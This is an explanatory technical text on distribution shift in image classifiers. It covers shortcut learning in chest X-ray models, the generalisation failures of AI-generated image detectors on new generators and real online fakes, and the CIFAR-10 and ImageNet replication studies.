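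A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its score within each hospital was also much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Pneumonia was about 28 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH ones, so a model could do well on the combined set by rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

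The network mentioned earlier, which identified the hospital an image came from, also recognised 95.6% of Indiana images. It relied strongly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

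Sources can also differ within one hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in emergency (32.8%). A model trained and used at a single hospital can therefore still learn to use an image's source as a shortcut.

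As in the cytology study, a network does not necessarily use all the source information it can detect. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained networks, describes an experiment in which Zhang filtered the features of UNI, a model for tissue slides. The filter lowered the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUROC for identifying disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the disease signal therefore did not depend on the hospital information that the filter removed.

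Zech and colleagues tested whether networks actually used the shortcut by varying its strength. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the percentage at each hospital varied between groups. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from the same mix and on the Indiana images.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
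|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals grew, whichever hospital had more cases, but the Indiana score did not. When prevalence was equal, there was almost no gap between the internal and Indiana scores. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison between hospitals, because the researchers controlled the link between hospital and disease. It is less clear that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

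### COVID-19 datasets with a separate source for each class

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers of COVID-19 classifiers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. In some datasets, the pneumonia images came from children aged one to five and the COVID-19 images mostly from adults, so a classifier could separate the classes by rib cage size alone. Detectors of AI-generated images can have the same problem when their real and generated images come from different sources.

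Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect using 655 X-rays of COVID-19 and 1,069 of other pneumonia. They cropped the images to the lungs, to remove as much text and as many arrows as possible, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 network. When trained on COVID-19 images from a German hospital and pneumonia images from the NIH, the network had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUROC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the network was probably using cues that were linked to the opposite diagnosis in the new sources.

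The researchers then took both classes from the regional health system of Valencia, Spain, where one team had prepared both collections. This weakened the shortcut. AUROC was 0.96 on the training sources and 0.63 on new ones. Training the network further on 80 images per class from two of the unseen sources raised performance on those sources, but heat maps didn't show whether it had learned signs of disease or the new sources' shortcuts.

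DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated which cues networks use to detect COVID-19 in radiographs. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did much worse on the first dataset. Simpler models had the same gap, so network size did not explain it.

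DeGrave and colleagues tested individual cues by editing the X-rays. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative image. In the negative image, the new marker raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive image, the swap reduced the odds by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds. These edits are better evidence than a heat map alone because they show that changing the cue changes the prediction.

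The X-rays also contained real signs of disease that the networks could use. When DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also changed markers and borders.

Some shortcuts also worked on the external images, so a good result at one external hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both places, a network can use it to score well on both. In the two-cue example, if the markers at a new hospital happened to match the label in 90% of images, OOD accuracy would be 90% even though the classifier didn't use the medical sign.

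### Labels that mean different things at different hospitals

Besides shortcuts, these gaps could also come from concept shift, where hospitals would label the same image differently. Cohen and colleagues, who favour this explanation, trained networks on large public X-ray datasets totalling more than 200,000 images and compared the networks on up to 18 findings.

Cohen and colleagues based their argument on how unevenly performance transferred between datasets. Models could recognise an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs across datasets, but their performance on pneumonia and "infiltration", a loosely defined term for cloudy areas, transferred poorly. Cohen and colleagues reasoned that if only the appearance of the images had changed, performance would not have transferred well for so many findings while varying so much for others. They also compared the NIH labels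 with labels that other teams had given the same images. For pneumonia, the F1 score between the two sets of labels was as low as 10%. They concluded that "NIH pneumonia" is best treated as its own category, and warned that retraining a model on a hospital's own data may only teach it local labelling habits.

The uneven transfer doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a source cue can be closely linked to one disease and not to another. The evidence that labels are unreliable is stronger and has grown. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two public datasets, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels overall, and with 15% to 45% of those for pneumonia. In 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist disagreed with the label, the original written report supported the radiologist.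 Labeling software had often misread phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia". The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differences in labelling explained the gap. The COVID-19 images from scientific papers probably showed visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers relabelled the Valencia images so that only those where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained, so shortcuts are the better explanation for it in those networks.

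The two explanations can also work together. Zech and colleagues report that their software labelled a Mount Sinai image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. This probably explains part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% prevalence, and would have strengthened the link between hospital and label that made the shortcut useful. Their engineered groups equalised the number of positive labels at the two hospitals, but the labelling standards still differed.

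### Chest drains in pneumothorax detection

A shortcut that exists at every hospital can still make a model useless for its purpose. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain already in place. A network that detects drains can score well at any hospital, but Zech and colleagues warned that it may miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

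The best-known measurement comes from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network, trained on NIH images, had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. In September 2026, Kina and Petersen, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), tested the shortcut more directly. They chose training images from CheXpert so that 75% of those with a pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of those without one did not. They then tested the networks on two kinds of images:

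- **Aligned images**, where the drain gives the right answer: pneumothorax with a drain, or neither.
- **Misaligned images**, where the drain gives the wrong answer: pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without pneumothorax.

A fully trained DenseNet-121 network had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned images and 0.226 on misaligned ones. It rated most healthy patients with drains as more likely to have a pneumothorax than patients with an untreated one. An ordinary test set with the same 75% association would hide much of this failure because most of its images would be aligned.

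Kina and Petersen then adjusted the network's predicted probabilities without retraining it. They did this separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. In the two-cue example, the disease marker raises the odds of disease by a factor of 99. Dividing the odds by 99 turns the probabilities of 99.7% and 96.1% into 80% and 20%, which depend only on the medical sign. On the X-rays, the correction brought the AUROC to about 0.73 for both aligned and misaligned images. The network had therefore learned some real signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had influenced its predictions more.

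To use the correction, developers must know about the shortcut in advance, and a person or another model must determine whether each new image shows a drain. The evidence for the correction is limited because the test set had only 100 images. The drain labels also came from a second network with an AUROC of 0.84, although Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions.

### Shortcuts in newer X-ray models

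The studies from 2018 to 2021 used networks that are old by current standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and train only a small classifier on its features. Kina and Petersen tested two such models on the drain task, keeping their weights fixed. MedSigLIP had an AUROC of 0.893 on aligned images and 0.568 on misaligned ones, and MedImageInsight had 0.898 and 0.642. These gaps were much smaller than DenseNet's, but the shortcut still had a large effect. After correction, MedImageInsight did better on misaligned images (0.893) than on aligned ones (0.730), which suggests that the correction went too far.

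In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues looked for the drain shortcut inside MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 probes to successive stages of its fixed image network and trained each one to detect pneumothorax on NIH images. The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.170 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

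The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP avoids the shortcut. Every patient in one group has a drain and no patient in the other does, so within either group the drain can't help separate patients with a pneumothorax from those without. In the two-cue example, the classifier that always follows the source cue would have an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups, with no gap. Comparing across groups, as Kina and Petersen did, is a better test. The drain labels for images without pneumothorax were also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that the dataset listed as having none.

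Pedersen and colleagues saw signs of a shortcut in how the probes' confidence developed. It stayed low through the early stages and rose from the thirteenth of 16 blocks onward for images with a pneumothorax. In earlier experiments, small, localised artificial cues, such as a red square added to an X-ray, affected confidence at late stages, and a chest drain is also a localised cue. However, confidence also rose for patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, so the probes may have been responding to the disease. The evidence is clearer that the final probe was overconfident, as its predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease.

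*RoentMod* (2025) tested newer models by editing images, much as DeGrave and colleagues did, but with a generator that adds a chosen disease to a normal X-ray. Adding one finding changed the predictions for unrelated findings in every model tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Ark+, a foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings. Some of these changes may be reasonable because certain diseases occur together, and some may arise because the generator altered more of the image than intended. The results still show that a model can use one disease as a cue for another, which will mislead it wherever the two occur together less often than in its training data.

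Public X-ray datasets also remain easy to tell apart. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to name the source of images from four of them, with an overall F1 score of 0.993. When they trained diagnostic networks on one of these datasets and tested them on another, some behaved like the classifier in the two-cue example. Averaged over six categories, a ResNet50 trained on NIH images and tested on MIMIC-CXR flagged 99.9% of the images that had a given finding and 99.9% of those that did not. Its AUROC was 0.664, so it still ranked the images better than chance. The cause may differ from the cause in the example, because this network was trained on a single dataset and could not learn which hospitals have more disease. A general difference in brightness or processing between the two datasets could have pushed nearly all its scores above the decision threshold.

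## Why detectors of AI-generated images fail on new images

A detector of AI-generated images classifies images as real or AI-generated. It should use traces left by image generators, because the label it predicts is the image's source, whereas in medical imaging the source is a distraction from the label. But those traces differ from one generator to the next, and companies keep releasing new generators. Nobody can collect images from a generator that doesn't exist yet, whereas a hospital group can eventually collect images from all its scanners.

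Researchers usually score detectors by balanced accuracy, which here averages the accuracy on generated images and the accuracy on real ones. If R is the recall on generated images and F is the false-positive rate, the share of real images that the detector flags by mistake, both in percent, then

balanced accuracy = (R + 100 − F) / 2

A detector that labels every image real has R = 0 and F = 0, so it scores 50%, as does one that labels every image generated. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score does not depend on the share of test images that are generated.

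### Cues that new images lack

Developers often take real and generated training images from different places. GenImage, a widely used collection, combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight generators. The real and generated images in such a collection can differ in file compression, size and subject, and a detector can learn to use any of these differences as a shortcut for telling them apart. Generators also leave faint patterns in the pixels, for instance when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size.

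Compression may affect detectors' scores a good deal. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) compressed all of GenImage's generated test images to reduce a known compression bias. The detector AIDE then had a balanced accuracy of 78.8% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention no such correction, and AIDE scored 99.8% on images from the same generator. Both groups used AIDE's publicly released weights, so compression is a likely cause of the gap, although other details of the tests may have contributed.

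New images can lack the cues a detector learned in training. A new generator leaves different pixel patterns. A local edit, such as erasing a car from a photograph, leaves most of the picture as the camera recorded it. Sharing an image online often compresses and resizes it, which weakens the patterns and makes real and generated files more alike.

### From one generator to another

Cao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on GenImage's photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Its balanced accuracy was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 99.7% on version 1.5, but 50.0% on BigGAN, an older generator with a different design. Most of the detectors they tested did well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but much worse on a variant of it tuned for photographic realism, even though both models were given the same prompts and settings.

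To fix this, they adjust the generator until it makes realistic images that fool the detector, then train the detector on those images. This raised the ResNet-50's average over seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1%, but its score on BigGAN stayed at about 50%.

In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors trained on images from one generator work on images from another, while controlling for some of the easy cues. They collected 72,965 figures from scientific papers and used Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 to generate 150,807 imitations. They saved every image in the same format, resized the generated figures to match the originals, and cut off the blank margins that GPT-Image-1.5 had added. They also split the data by paper, so that images from the same paper didn't appear in both the training and test sets.

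A detector called Effort, trained on real and Nano Banana figures, caught 97.6% of new Nano Banana figures but only 28.4% of GPT figures (its recall on each). It also recognised 99.7% of real figures, so its balanced accuracy fell from 98.6% to 64.1%. Average recall across nine detectors fell from 83.3% to 48.7% when they were trained on Nano Banana figures and tested on GPT ones, and from 87.5% to 26.1% when the generators were swapped. The detectors had probably learned patterns specific to one generator. Some of those patterns may be traces of the resizing that Hu and colleagues applied to the generated figures.

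Training Effort on figures from both generators raised its recall on GPT figures from 28.4% to 95.8% but lowered its recall on Nano Banana figures from 97.6% to 92.6%. Lightly compressing the test figures, by saving them as JPEGs at quality 95, cut this version's average accuracy over real, GPT and Nano Banana figures from 95.6% to 71.6%. A detector that labeled every figure as generated would score 66.7%, so Effort had probably begun to label most of the real figures as generated.

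Some recent detectors transfer better, though unevenly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes FOX, a detector made by lightly adapting DINOv3, a network pretrained on images alone. On images from 14 generators absent from its training data, FOX had an average AUROC of 0.974, ranging from 0.900 on Adobe's Firefly to 1.000 on Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3.

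Scores on held-out images from the training collection did not show how well FOX would transfer to new sources. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared four versions of the adapted network, and all four had an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999 on the held-out images. On Chameleon, a set of photographs and realistic generated images from photography and art websites, the same versions ranged from 0.799 to 0.972. The best version had an advantage on Chameleon because the researchers used that set to decide when to stop training it. But it also did best on GenImage, which they did not use for that decision. It scored 0.997 there, compared with 0.950 for the version they had chosen using the training collection.

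### Fakes that circulated online

A detector's score can vary widely between benchmarks. In *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025), a detector called SAFE scored over 95% on three benchmarks and about 50% on three others. The fake images in many of these test sets come from a chosen generator or from accounts that openly post AI art, so the sets may contain few of the fakes that people use to deceive.

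To build *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from news events and online claims instead. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 photographs of related subjects. Language models searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for candidates and drafted labels. Human reviewers kept a fake only if there was evidence about that particular image, such as an admission by its creator, the original photograph, a watermark or a published investigation. The team used no AI-image detector to select images. The main results use images cropped to remove any surrounding text or buttons from the post.

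Ten visual detectors (image classifiers built to detect AI-generated images) averaged 58.0% balanced accuracy. Six multimodal models trained for forensic work averaged 60.4%, and eight general-purpose multimodal models (language models that also accept images) averaged 73.1%. The table shows how recall and false alarms combine to give five of the individual models' scores.

| Model | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Average on eight earlier benchmarks |
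|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518, visual | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% | 95.0% |
| B-Free, visual | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 86.9% |
| PGC, visual | 15.5% | 14.6% | 50.5% | 76.2% |
| FakeVLM, forensic | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, general | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% | not tested |

PE-518 missed more than three quarters of the fakes. Its balanced accuracy is above 50% only because it flagged so few real photographs. FakeVLM has nearly the same balanced accuracy, but it caught two thirds of the fakes and flagged half of the real photographs. A news desk would use these two detectors very differently, so balanced accuracy should be reported with the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs flagged.

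On the eight earlier benchmarks, PE-518 had caught 92.7% of fakes on average and wrongly flagged 2.7% of real images. Its whole decline therefore came from missed fakes. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because its AUROC also fell, from 0.986 to 0.566. Yu and colleagues had trained PE-518 partly on images from WildRF, one of the eight benchmarks, but it still averaged 94.4% on the other seven, so good results on outside test sets did not predict this failure.

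Captions and screenshot borders explain little of the decline. When the 126 fakes that came with surrounding material were cropped to the picture, the number PE-518 caught rose only from 13 to 18. Local edits were particularly hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had 20 edited images with their original photographs, and PE-518 never classified both images in a pair correctly. It gave the edit a higher fake score than the original in only 9 pairs. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph submitted as proof of clearing a fire hazard, and none of the 24 models tested could distinguish the two versions. The benchmark does not separate the effects of edits, photographic realism and online sharing, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the overall decline.

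The general-purpose models can also use knowledge of the world. Kimi-K3 flagged a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation mentioned that the real sign had survived the January 2025 wildfires. GPT-5.6-sol judged the same picture real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

These models also used the text around an image. Cropping lowered their average recall by 12.8 points on the 126 images, and by 44.8 points on the 12 where it removed both a sign of AI generation and text describing the claim. Some of the fakes may also have been in the models' training data. Yu and colleagues did not test the models on the eight earlier benchmarks, so the models' higher average here doesn't show that they have a smaller OOD gap.

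### What a set of documented fakes leaves out

A fake can enter WildAIGC-Bench only if someone noticed it and there is evidence of how it was made. The most convincing fakes may never attract a fact-checker, in which case detectors miss a larger share of the fakes in circulation than of those in the benchmark. Fact-checkers may also ignore crude fakes that fool nobody, and leaving those out would make detectors look worse than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Some labels depend on invisible watermarks, so the benchmark is more likely to include fakes from generators that add them.

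The photographs come from fewer places than the fakes. Two news sites, Australia's ABC and the American ABC News, supplied 378 of the 638 photographs, so the false-positive rates may not hold for ordinary phone pictures. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since the 95% interval for PE-518's balanced accuracy was 58.4% to 62.7% when Yu and colleagues resampled whole source pages.

Fakes also make up almost half of the benchmark, but they may be much rarer where people use a detector. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake and PE-518 kept the same error rates, it would catch about 23 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 170 photographs.

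### A detector with over 95% on images from the web

PE-SMP, a detector that Guo and colleagues described in November 2026, seems to contradict these results. They trained it only on GenImage's photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, yet its balanced accuracy was between 95.0% and 98.3% on four sets of images from the web: Chameleon, CommunityAI, SocialRF and WildRF. Most of the other detectors they tested scored between 46% and 75% on these sets. PE-SMP also averaged 96.0% on images from nine recent generators, including Nano Banana and GPT-4o.

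PE-SMP uses a large pretrained network, the Perception Encoder, with fixed weights. It divides images into 16 groups by content and learns two reference points in each group, one for real images and one for generated ones. It checks whether a new image's features are closer to the real or the generated reference points, giving more weight to the groups the image resembles. This lets it compare a picture of a bird mainly with pictures of other animals, for example, instead of applying one rule to every subject.

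The test sets appear to share few images or generators with the training set, but the design of PE-SMP may have been fitted to one of them, Chameleon. PE-SMP uses 16 groups, the number that scored best on Chameleon in Guo and colleagues' comparison, at 96.1%. It scored 63.6% with 4 groups and 73.9% with 64. If they used this comparison to choose the number of groups, the Chameleon result includes some of the adaptivity gap that comes from tuning a model to its test set. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, stayed between 98.8% and 99.5%, so the number of groups mainly affected which images fell on each side of the threshold.

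The Perception Encoder may be another link to the test sets, because its pretraining data could include images from the same websites. Guo and colleagues do not examine this possible overlap.

The four web sets also fall into two pairs with similar sources. Chameleon and CommunityAI both take fakes from art-sharing sites such as ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, while SocialRF and WildRF both draw on Reddit, Facebook and Twitter. The four high scores are therefore closer to two independent results than to four. In SocialRF, the real images come from photography hashtags and the generated ones from AI-art hashtags, so differences in subject matter could help a detector on that set.

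None of this shows that the scores are inflated, and the results on nine newer generators are good evidence that PE-SMP learned more than the marks that Stable Diffusion leaves. But they do not show that it would catch the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench, which Guo and colleagues did not test it on. PE-518, which uses a smaller version of the same encoder with adjusted weights, had scored 90.9% on Chameleon.

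It is especially uncertain whether PE-SMP can reliably detect edited photographs. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained it on images from ProGAN, an older generator, and tested it on real pictures that a network had enlarged and sharpened. The edited pictures show the same scenes as the originals and differ only in fine detail. PE-SMP's balanced accuracy in this test was 67.1%.

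## What happened when CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were collected again

X-rays from another hospital and fakes from another generator can differ from the training images in many ways. A dataset replication tests a much milder change. Researchers collect a new test set from the same source as the old one, using the same procedure, and run existing classifiers on it. In 2019, Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used image classification benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

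### How the researchers built the new test sets

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Its creators chose the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and collected new images from Tiny Images in nearly the same proportions. The proportions matter because some classes are unusual mixtures. For example, the most common airplane keyword is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked candidates using the original instructions, and a second removed unclear ones. After they deleted near-duplicates, about 2,000 images remained, and this test set is now called CIFAR-10.1.

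The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Its creators never published the labels of the official test set, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set. Recht and colleagues therefore replicated the validation set:

1. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied almost all the validation images, for photographs taken just after the ImageNet collection period. This gave them 208,145 candidates.
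2. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers selected the images that contained an object of a named class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the grids also included some original validation images.
3. For each class, they sampled ten candidates that workers had selected about as often as the original images of that class.
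4. They inspected every image and replaced incorrect ones and near-duplicates, repeating this until the set stopped changing after 33 rounds.

The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNet-V2. The researchers did not measure any classifier's accuracy on the new images until both sets were final.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results.

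| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

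These are top-1 accuracies, which count only a model's first choice. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's first five choices, fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of the annual ImageNet competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. No CIFAR-10 model moved by more than four places, and the four best ImageNet models remained the top four on the new set, though in a different order. The old test sets were therefore still a good way to choose between models.

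A straight line describes the ImageNet results closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For PNASNet, the line gives 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 = 71.8%, 0.4 points below the measured 72.2%. For AlexNet, it gives 42.5%, 1.5 points too low. The line is much less accurate for Fisher vectors, a method from before the era of deep networks. Fisher vectors scored 35.1% on the original set and 24.1% on the new one, but the line predicts 18.8%, 5.3 points too low. Applying the probit transform to both accuracies gives a better fit over the whole range.

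### Three possible causes of the drop

Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. Writing A for a model's accuracy, the three-part split from the first section is

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The terms are, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalisation gap. Researchers can measure A_S and A_S′ but not A_D or A_D′, so they know only the sum of the three gaps and have to judge each one indirectly.

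The generalisation gap, or random error, is too small to explain most of the drops. It is at most about one point on ImageNet-V2, as calculated earlier, and slightly more on CIFAR-10.1.

The usual suspected cause of the drop in accuracy was the adaptivity gap. Researchers had spent almost a decade adjusting their models to score well on these test sets, and some of the improvement might have applied only to those particular images. If so, later models, which had been tuned more, should have lost more accuracy on new images, and a plot of new accuracy against old would have a slope below 1.

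The measured slope was above 1 on both benchmarks, at 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). From AlexNet to PNASNet, for example, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original ImageNet images and by 28.2 points on the new ones. If a quarter of the original gain had come from tuning to those images, and the rest had carried over point for point, accuracy on the new images would have risen by only 19.8 points.

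This argument does not rule out every kind of overfitting. As Recht and colleagues point out, reusing the test set could have raised every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. A shift to harder images could also steepen the line by itself and so hide some overfitting.

A separate experiment on ImageNet partly addresses these objections. Recht and colleagues moved the validation images into the training data, held out an equal number of training images, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. They did this five times, with a different held-out set each time. If ResNet-50's design had suited only the validation images, it should have done worse on the held-out sets. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on all five, 92.5% on the original validation set and 84.7% on ImageNet-V2. The test is imperfect because developers also tune their designs for high training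 accuracy. A cleaner test would need a second set of images from the original collection that nobody had used, and Recht and colleagues recommend that creators of future benchmarks keep such a set hidden for several years.

It is less clear why reusing the test sets so much did so little harm. One possibility is that standard training methods produce similar models, which leaves little room to pick one that happens to suit a particular test set.

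### Checks on CIFAR-10

With the other two explanations weakened, the distribution gap became the leading one. Recht and colleagues first checked several more specific causes on CIFAR-10.

Overlap between the training and test sets explained very little of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10. About 800 of the 10,000 original test images had near-duplicates in the training set, and most models classified almost all of these 800 correctly. If a model has 93% accuracy overall and 100% on these images, its accuracy on the rest is (93 − 0.08 × 100) / 0.92 = 92.4%. Removing them therefore lowers its score by 0.6 points, while models with similar overall accuracy lost about 8 points on the new test set.

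Retuning a VGG network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to only 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data barely changed accuracy on the other half.

The researchers also trained networks to tell the old test images from the new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This result is compatible with a distribution gap. By the mathematical limit described earlier, a distribution gap of 8 points requires a total variation distance of only 0.08, and at that distance no network could be right more than 54% of the time.

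Nine graduate students labelled roughly the hardest 5% of each test set, measured by how many models got each image wrong. Their average accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new images. The new sample had only 115 images, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the new images were harder only for the models.

### Selection frequency

On ImageNet, the most important clue was an image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who select it when asked for images of its class. A clear photograph of an African elephant scores close to 1. Images in the class "nail" (the metal fastener) score lower because many workers think of fingernails.

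Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using different rules for selection frequency. They checked the labels of all three by hand.

| Test set | How they chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 |
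| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Researchers usually mean MatchedFrequency when they refer to ImageNet-V2. The change in accuracy is relative to the original validation set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment.

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 percentage points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. Even when every label is correct, a score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the benchmark's creators filtered the images.

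But selection frequency did not seem to explain the drop on ImageNet-V2, because Recht and colleagues had matched it between the old and new images. Within the same band of selection frequency, models still did worse on the new images, by 5 to 10 points in the highest and lowest bands and by about 20 in the middle ones.

### How noisy matching made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, which is the share of a very large number of workers who would select the image. The noise does not favour high or low values for any single image, but it still biases the matched set.

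Suppose, for example, that workers select a clear image 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear, because its creators had already filtered them, compared with 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. Ten workers judge each image, and a researcher matches Flickr images with exactly eight votes to ImageNet images with the same number. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight votes, and a doubtful one has a 4.4% chance.

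| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with eight votes | 0.80 × 19.4% = 15.5% | 0.30 × 19.4% = 5.8% |
| Doubtful, with eight votes | 0.20 × 4.4% = 0.9% | 0.70 × 4.4% = 3.1% |
| Share of clear images among those with eight votes | 94.6% | 65.4% |
| Their average true selection frequency | 87.9% | 76.2% |

Both groups have a measured selection frequency of exactly 80%, but more of the Flickr images are doubtful ones that reached that figure by chance. If a classifier is right on 80% of clear images and 50% of doubtful ones, it scores 78.4% on the matched ImageNet images and 69.6% on the Flickr images, a gap of 8.8 points that comes entirely from the matching.

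This is regression to the mean. If ten new workers judged the same images, each group's average score would move toward the average of the pool it came from, and the Flickr pool has the lower average.

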